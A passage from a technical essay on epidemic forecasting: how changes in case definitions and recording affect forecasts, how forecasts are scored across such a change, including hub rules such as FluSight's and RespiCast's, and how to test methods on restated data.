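To find out what the survey contributed, Birrell and colleagues refitted the model to the data available in March 2021, 2022 and 2023, with all the survey results, without the last eight weeks, and with none. Without any survey data, the estimated sizes of past infection peaks varied considerably from year to year. They also compared estimates of when admissions would peak in the second Omicron wave:

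| Analysis | Estimated peak in admissions |
|---|---|
| March 2023, all survey data | 1 April 2022 |
| March 2022, all survey data | 7 April 2022 |
| March 2022, last eight weeks of survey missing | 9 April 2022 |
| March 2022, no survey data | 11 April 2022 |

The first row is the benchmark, although it is also a model estimate. The survey brought the date four days closer to the benchmark. All versions fitted the series they used very well, so a close fit was not evidence that the estimated infections were right.

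The third model, from Imperial College London, used community tests for as long as they were available. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, fitted it to the share of community tests among people over 25 that were positive, together with the REACT-1 survey, admissions, beds, deaths and antibodies. Perez-Guzman, Knock and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological drivers of transmissibility and severity of SARS-CoV-2 in England*, extended the model to February 2022 and added the ONS survey and data on variants.

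Perez-Guzman and colleagues estimated that, in a population without immunity, Alpha would kill 3.0% of infected people and Delta 2.1%, whereas studies that followed people who had tested positive found Delta more dangerous. They argue that those studies covered only the short period when the variants overlapped and depended on who sought a test at the time. But their own model had no representative data on deaths by variant, and Alpha spread while hospitals were overstretched, so they acknowledge that the model may have attributed some of the effect of poor hospital conditions to Alpha. Fitting many series helps to separate competing explanations only when at least one series responds differently to them.

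### Newer work on the value of case counts

Researchers still disagree about whether these models should use case counts. Wood and colleagues (2025) compared England's cases with the ONS survey and concluded that cases are a poor guide to changes in prevalence. In response, *Modelling Under-Reported Data* (2025) reconstructs prevalence from community test results, supplemented with REACT-1, and argues that good case data can support a reasonable reconstruction in an appropriate model. The reconstruction covers a short period, which favours the case data because the ascertainment rate has less time to change.

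*Joint Modeling of Two Stochastic Processes* (2026) fits wastewater and hospital admissions together under three assumptions about case recording, one in which it is complete and two in which it is incomplete in different ways. Assuming incomplete recording raised the estimated number of infected people but did not change the timing or relative size of the peaks. In simulations under one of the incomplete-recording assumptions, which drew on testing policy, the observed wastewater and admissions stayed within the range of 95% of the simulated series. Uncertainty about θ is therefore a smaller problem for forecasting when a wave will peak than for forecasting how many people it will infect.

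### Forecasters that read the notice

An agency usually announces a new rule in words, which someone has to convert into a date or a factor before the models above can use it. Forecasters built on language models can take the announcement directly, along with the past counts. *Context is Key* (2024) presents a benchmark for forecasting with text that contains essential information, and includes a study with human participants on whether the text was relevant. The paper predicts that such methods will improve accuracy and make good forecasts available to more people, but warns that people could rely too heavily on automated decisions.

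A notice about a recording change typically gives the date and direction but not the size. In the example where community testing starts on day 4, a forecaster who reads the notice on day 3 knows that the count will rise above 1,000 but has to guess by how much. The notice is more useful on the evening of day 4, when the count has reached 2,500. The forecaster cannot tell from the numbers alone whether the rise is a lasting step, a wave or a one-off error, but the notice makes a step by far the most likely.

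A fair test of this ability would keep the numbers the same and change only the text. The model would forecast the same series with a correct notice, no notice, a notice about a neighbouring region and a notice with the wrong date. If it raises its forecast after every notice, it is not checking whether the change applies to the series. Past epidemics are poor test material because the model's training data may include their outcomes. Adding artificial steps to unpublished series would avoid this problem.

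The two approaches could also be combined, with a language model extracting the date, the series affected and the direction of the change from the notice, and the epidemic model then estimating the size of the jump from admissions or a survey. A wrong date would still cause errors, but checking one date against the notice would be easier for a forecaster than checking a whole forecast.

### Explanation against speed

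The Oxford forecasts described in the previous section contain no equation for infection. The case for them, made in an Economics Observatory article from summer 2020, is that forecasts that start from the latest data adjust to a break sooner than many epidemiological and statistical models, which hold relationships constant and so adapt only well after the break has happened.

The Warwick group's experience supports part of this criticism. Keeling and colleagues found that their estimates took about 20 days to reliably reflect a change in transmission. Their early forecasts of London's admissions were too high, and including a step in transmission from 13 May 2020 led to another large overestimate. Some regional fits went wrong because reporting had changed. The team also had to produce results every two or three days, sometimes before the fitting had fully converged.

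Structural modellers value their models for doing things that a projected trend cannot. Keeling and colleagues point out that a line fitted to admissions cannot combine several series or predict the effect of a further policy change. Knock and colleagues estimated that starting England's first lockdown a week earlier would have cut first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% interval 15,900 to 38,400). The Oxford method cannot produce such an estimate.

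Lauer, Brown and Reich (2020), in *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health*, add that a forecast of an outbreak can look wrong because it prompted the government to prevent the outbreak. They suggest issuing separate forecasts for different interventions and think transmission models may be best suited to this, but they want such forecasts examined closely because the assumptions are so strong.

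In *Toward World Models for Epidemiology*, Memon, Su and colleagues (2026) let the recording process depend on policy, because a government's decisions change both the epidemic and the way people get tested. They argue that a model with the wrong structure can still make accurate short-term forecasts, so accuracy alone does not make a model useful for policy. Their framework is conceptual, and their case studies illustrate the problem but do not test forecasts across a real change in recording rules.

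The relationships in structural models have also become less fixed since 2020. Warwick moved to weekly estimates of how strongly people were limiting their contacts, and the Virginia model adjusts β every week until its cases match the reported ones. After a jump in recording, a β fitted weekly rises for a week and then returns to about its old value, so the model's case forecasts can recover almost as quickly as a statistical method's. But the model's infection count stays too high, and smoothing the recent values of β carries some of the false growth into the projection. The Virginia team scales its forecasts of admissions and deaths to the last two weeks of data, which limits their error.

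Structural models, like the Oxford forecasts, become more sensitive to minor movements in the data as they become more flexible. When Keeling and colleagues allowed transmission to change in eight periods instead of three, this sensitivity dramatically changed the estimated growth rate for London. The parameter allowed to change quickly should be θ if a recording rule has just changed and β if a new variant has just arrived.

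For forecasting next week's published count after an unexplained jump, a fast statistical method is usually the better choice because it doesn't require deciding what caused the jump. A hospital planning for a wave two months away, or a government considering a lockdown, also needs an estimate of infections. According to the Economics Observatory article, neither kind of model is better in general, and models combining the two are feasible.

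It also suggests using the statistical forecasts as a benchmark, because they show roughly what would have happened without an intervention. That works only if the recording rules stay the same. Suppose a lockdown cuts infections from 10,000 to 6,000 a day while new testing sites raise θ from 10% to 25%. The benchmark forecast is 1,000 recorded cases a day and the outcome is 1,500, so the lockdown appears to have raised infections by half, although it actually cut them by 40%.

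## Scoring forecasts when the target has been redefined

Suppose a forecaster predicts 1,000 cases for next Monday, and the agency widens its case definition over the weekend. On Monday it publishes 1,400. The old definition would have given 1,000, so the forecast was right about the number it was meant to predict. A scoring program that compares it with the published figure still records it as 400 too low, an error of 40% of the forecast or 29% of the published figure.

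Prediction intervals make the penalty steeper. FluSight's evaluators use the weighted interval score (WIS), and so does *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025), which covers ECDC's forecasting hub, RespiCast. Lower scores are better. The WIS combines the error of the median with scores for intervals of several widths. If the outcome y lies above a 95% interval from l to u, that interval's score is

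(u − l) + (2 / 0.05) × (y − u)

A 95% interval from 804 to 1,196 scores 392, its width, if the outcome is 1,000. If the outcome is 1,400, it scores 392 + 40 × 204 = 8,552. The weighted interval score (WIS) rises less because narrower intervals carry milder penalties. With the 23 quantiles that FluSight requires and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 100, the WIS averages about 50 on ordinary days and is about 325 on a day when the redefinition raises the outcome to 1,400. One such day adds as much to the total score as six or seven ordinary days.

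When forecasts are issued daily, only one forecast made a day ahead spans the change in definition, but seven made a week ahead do. Evaluators have to choose a rule for scoring these forecasts, and the choice can determine which model ranks first.

### Four ways to score across the change

Scoring against the old definition tests the forecaster on the number they predicted. If the target day passed before the change, the evaluator can use the data version published at the time. If the forecast spans the change, the evaluator can score it this way only if the agency keeps publishing the old count beside the new one.

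The evaluator can instead multiply the forecast and its interval by a bridging factor. With a factor of 1.40, the forecast of 1,000 becomes 1,400 and the error is zero. With 1.30, the lower end of the range from the four-week parallel run described earlier, the same perfect forecast becomes 1,300 and has an error of 100. The evaluator should estimate the factor from the counts and fix it before looking at the scores, because a factor tuned to reduce forecast errors would favour whichever model it was tuned on.

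Leaving the affected dates out of the scoring requires no estimate. But it discards evidence about how well models adapt to a sudden change, and the evaluator has to decide when the effects of the change end.

Scoring every model against the final data is the simplest rule and leaves the least room for manipulation. It also measures what mattered to anyone who had to plan for the published figure. It treats all models alike, but it is not neutral between them. Suppose a second model had forecast 1,150:

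| Scoring rule | Error of the forecast of 1,000 | Error of the forecast of 1,150 |
|---|---|---|
| Count under the old definition (1,000) | 0 | 150 |
| Forecast × 1.40, against the new count | 0 | 210 |
| Date left out | – | – |
| New count (1,400) | 400 | 250 |

The final data reward the model that overestimated cases, because its error happened to point the same way as the redefinition.

Over a longer period, the speed of adjustment matters too. The next table shows the typical (root mean square) errors of two methods from the running example on seven-day forecasts for 60 days, half of them under each definition. The methods are the no-change forecast and the autoregression with a long-run mean, which the forecaster resets from 1,000 to 1,400 on day 8 of the new definition.

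| Scoring rule | Autoregression | No change |
|---|---|---|
| Final data, history restated | 351 | 342 |
| Final data, jump left in | 200 | 185 |
| Definition in force when the forecaster made the forecast | 144 | 123 |
| Forecasts that span the change multiplied by 1.40 | 147 | 127 |
| First 7 days of the new definition left out | 150 | 125 |
| First 14 days left out | 94 | 121 |

The no-change forecast wins under the first five rules and loses under the last. Its lead comes from days 8 to 14, when the autoregression was still forecasting a return to 1,000. A health department choosing a method for live use should keep those days in the score, since a forecaster who was slow to reset the mean did issue bad forecasts that week, but a researcher who wants to know which method suits an epidemic with stable recording can reasonably drop them.

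The first row has the largest errors. If the agency restates its history, every forecast made before the change is on the wrong scale, including those whose target dates had long passed. These shared errors are large enough to hide the differences between the methods.

Dividing each score by that of a simple baseline does not fix this problem. On the seven dates where forecasts span the change, the autoregression's typical error is 99% of the no-change forecast's, compared with 78% on ordinary days, so including those dates makes a good model look mediocre. Scoring the logarithms of the counts stops the largest states from dominating the total, because a factor of 1.4 then adds about 0.34 to the error everywhere. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports such an analysis alongside the ordinary one, and the same five models came top in each season.

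### What evaluators have done

Castle and colleagues said their forecasts of UK deaths up to 29 April 2020 were not comparable with later outcomes. Their published comparison with Los Alamos starts on 30 April, although Los Alamos had been issuing forecasts since 5 April, so they seem to have left out the earlier dates. They kept the dates of the two later revisions, in July and August, in the comparison.

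Castle and colleagues used another rule for IHME, which had switched to a different measure of deaths after the UK redefinition. They scored it on its own definition, using the outcomes it reported the following week. This is fair to IHME, but scores on two series are not strictly comparable, since one series may be easier to forecast. The rule may also have had little effect on the published scores. The 18 forecasts run only to 2 August, so if the redefinition was the 28-day limit of 12 August, it came after every outcome in the comparison.

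Naming the data source in advance avoids some of these disputes. In *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, forecasts refer to either ECDC or Johns Hopkins data. The choice can matter a great deal. For UK deaths on 29 April 2020, the same forecast could have been nearly right against one series and badly wrong against the other.

The first US COVID-19 hub named the Johns Hopkins series as its source, and its guidelines, *covid19 forecast hub*, warned that the series occasionally contained revisions. If a source revises its history, the same forecast can still get two different scores, depending on when the data were downloaded. An earlier FluSight rule, in CDC's *Forecast Evaluation*, avoided this by also fixing the data version. The evaluators would use the figures as they stood in week 28 of the year, after the season.

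The evaluation of the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons similarly used data as of 12 September 2022 and 13 June 2023. The evaluators started scoring at the first forecast date after two weeks of compulsory influenza reports from hospitals, to limit the effect of this known recording change on the results. Teams had been submitting forecasts since 10 January, so this removed six forecast dates. It could not remove the effect on the models' training data.

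Ordinary revisions in those seasons were small. In 2021–22, 94% of updates to a state's weekly figure changed it by fewer than 10 admissions, as did 83% in 2022–23. The final data version is a sensible default under those conditions because it hardly differs from the first, but the two differ widely when the target is redefined.

### The hubs' rules in 2025 and 2026

In CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026*, the hospital admissions target is the number reported to the National Healthcare Safety Network. CDC encourages teams to allow for uncertainty in the figures hospitals first report. A team therefore has to predict how those figures will be revised as well as how the epidemic will develop.

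FluSight also asks for the probability that admissions will increase, decrease or stay stable, and CDC scores this on finalized data at the end of the season. Suppose a state has a steady 100 admissions a week and a new rule raises the count to 140. If the agency doesn't revise the earlier weeks, a forecast of "stable" may be marked wrong, because only changes of fewer than 10 admissions are automatically stable. If it restates them under the new rule, both weeks show 140 and the forecast is right. But restating hurts forecasts of the number itself, because a prediction of 100 for a week before the new rule would then be scored against 140.

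The main guidelines for CDC's current *COVID-19 Forecast Hub* specify which column of the dataset teams must predict. They list a preliminary data release on Wednesday and an official one on Friday, but contain no rule on revised or anomalous data.

Flu MetroCast, which collects forecasts for US cities and counties, scores them on official data during the season and again in a pre-registered evaluation at the end. Under epiENGAGE's *Flu MetroCast Hub 2025-2026 Guidelines*, the hub would collect forecasts only for New York City, which has its own data source, if the US government shutdown that had paused federal data releases was still in force on 19 November 2025. New York's target is visits for influenza-like illness, while the target elsewhere is visits for influenza, so an average score across all locations would mix two definitions.

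ECDC scores RespiCast forecasts against the files in the hub's target-data folder. It postponed deciding how to treat retrospective corrections until it had more snapshots of the data (*Frequently Asked Questions*, 2024). That was reasonable for a hub less than a year old, but a team joining then could not know which version of the data would be used to score its forecasts.

None of these guidelines has a rule for a change of definition mid-season. But CDC began collecting FluSight forecasts of a second target, the share of emergency department visits due to influenza, partly so that it could switch the target it communicates if data availability changed. If only one of the two targets changes, the other gives evaluators an unbroken series, though this doesn't settle how to score the one that changed.

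As a simpler precaution, Delphi's *Recent scores* (2026) plots the states with the largest average revisions alongside the scores and labels them as the most likely to need their data substituted. Readers can then check whether a poor score comes from a state whose data was heavily revised.

### Testing on restated data

Forecasters usually choose a method by testing it on past data, but this test is misleading when the history has been restated. The restated file has about 1,400 cases a day throughout, so it doesn't contain the jump. In the 60-day example, the typical error on the restated file is 114 for the autoregression and 147 for the no-change forecast. In live use, when the data included the jump, the errors were 200 and 185 respectively. Testing on the restated file therefore favours the autoregression, which did worse in live use, and understates its error by 43%.

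The leak is the same as in the Google influenza forecasts described earlier, where the model had used later revisions of the data. A redefinition can do more damage because it changes the whole history at once, and waiting a few weeks for late records does not remove its effect.

A sound test repeats the forecaster's position on each past date:

1. Load the data version published on that date, along with any notices the agency had issued by then.
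2. Fit the model to that version alone and store its forecast.
3. Move to the next date and repeat.
4. Score all the stored forecasts against a version chosen beforehand, with a fixed rule for dates that span a redefinition.

A forecaster at the time could have read the notices of the definition change, so a test that withholds them is too hard for methods that rely on human judgement. Including notices published after the forecast date makes the test too easy.

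This procedure needs archived versions, and saving them takes little effort. The Flu Scenario Modeling Hub, which compares longer-range projections, automatically moves each past version of its target data to an archive folder and adds the date to the file name, according to the hub's *auxiliary data*. If nobody saved the old files, a forecaster who knows the date and size of the change can approximate them by dividing the earlier values by the bridging factor. This restores the jump but cannot recover ordinary revisions.

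*Respi-Radar*, Belgium's evaluation of its winter alert system, compares the figures that experts had each week in 2023–24 with the consolidated ones. The weekly figures from general practices and nursing homes were slightly off, but their trends were right. Those for hospital admissions with severe respiratory infection were too low in November and December 2023, because the network of reporting hospitals was expanding and the collection method had changed. A model tested on the consolidated admissions would have had better information than the experts did.

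### What to state with a forecast

Rosenfeld and Tibshirani argue that agencies should make data definitions consistent where possible, and document and prominently communicate any remaining inconsistencies. Forecasters can do the same for their targets. On its page, the Oxford team warned in general terms that it could "only provide forecasts of what is measured", and that definitions differ between countries and may change.

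A general warning doesn't help a reader judge a particular number. ECDC's *Background* warns that RespiCast forecasts reflect reported data and not necessarily the underlying disease, and advises readers to look at trends instead of absolute numbers. This is good advice for comparing countries, whose systems differ, but it fails at a redefinition, when a rise from 1,000 to 1,400 caused by the new definition looks like a trend.

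CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) predicts about 3,600 US hospital admissions for the week ending 24 October, with a 95% interval of 2,500 to 5,800. It describes the 3,800 admissions in the latest week of data as those "so far reported". It also explains why the chart omits the months of voluntary reporting in 2024, and lists the places where fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported in the latest week. The list includes the country as a whole and 33 of the 52 jurisdictions, so a reader can see that a rise next week might come from hospitals catching up on their reporting.

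A forecast of daily cases could carry the same information in four lines, the last of which commits the forecaster to a scoring rule before anyone knows the outcome:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | New cases by date of report; a positive laboratory test required |
| Data version | The agency's file as published on the evening of 3 June |
| Known changes | From 8 June the agency will also count probable cases; the forecast makes no allowance for this |
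| Scoring | Laboratory-confirmed count if the agency still publishes it; otherwise, forecasts made before 8 June for later dates are left out |
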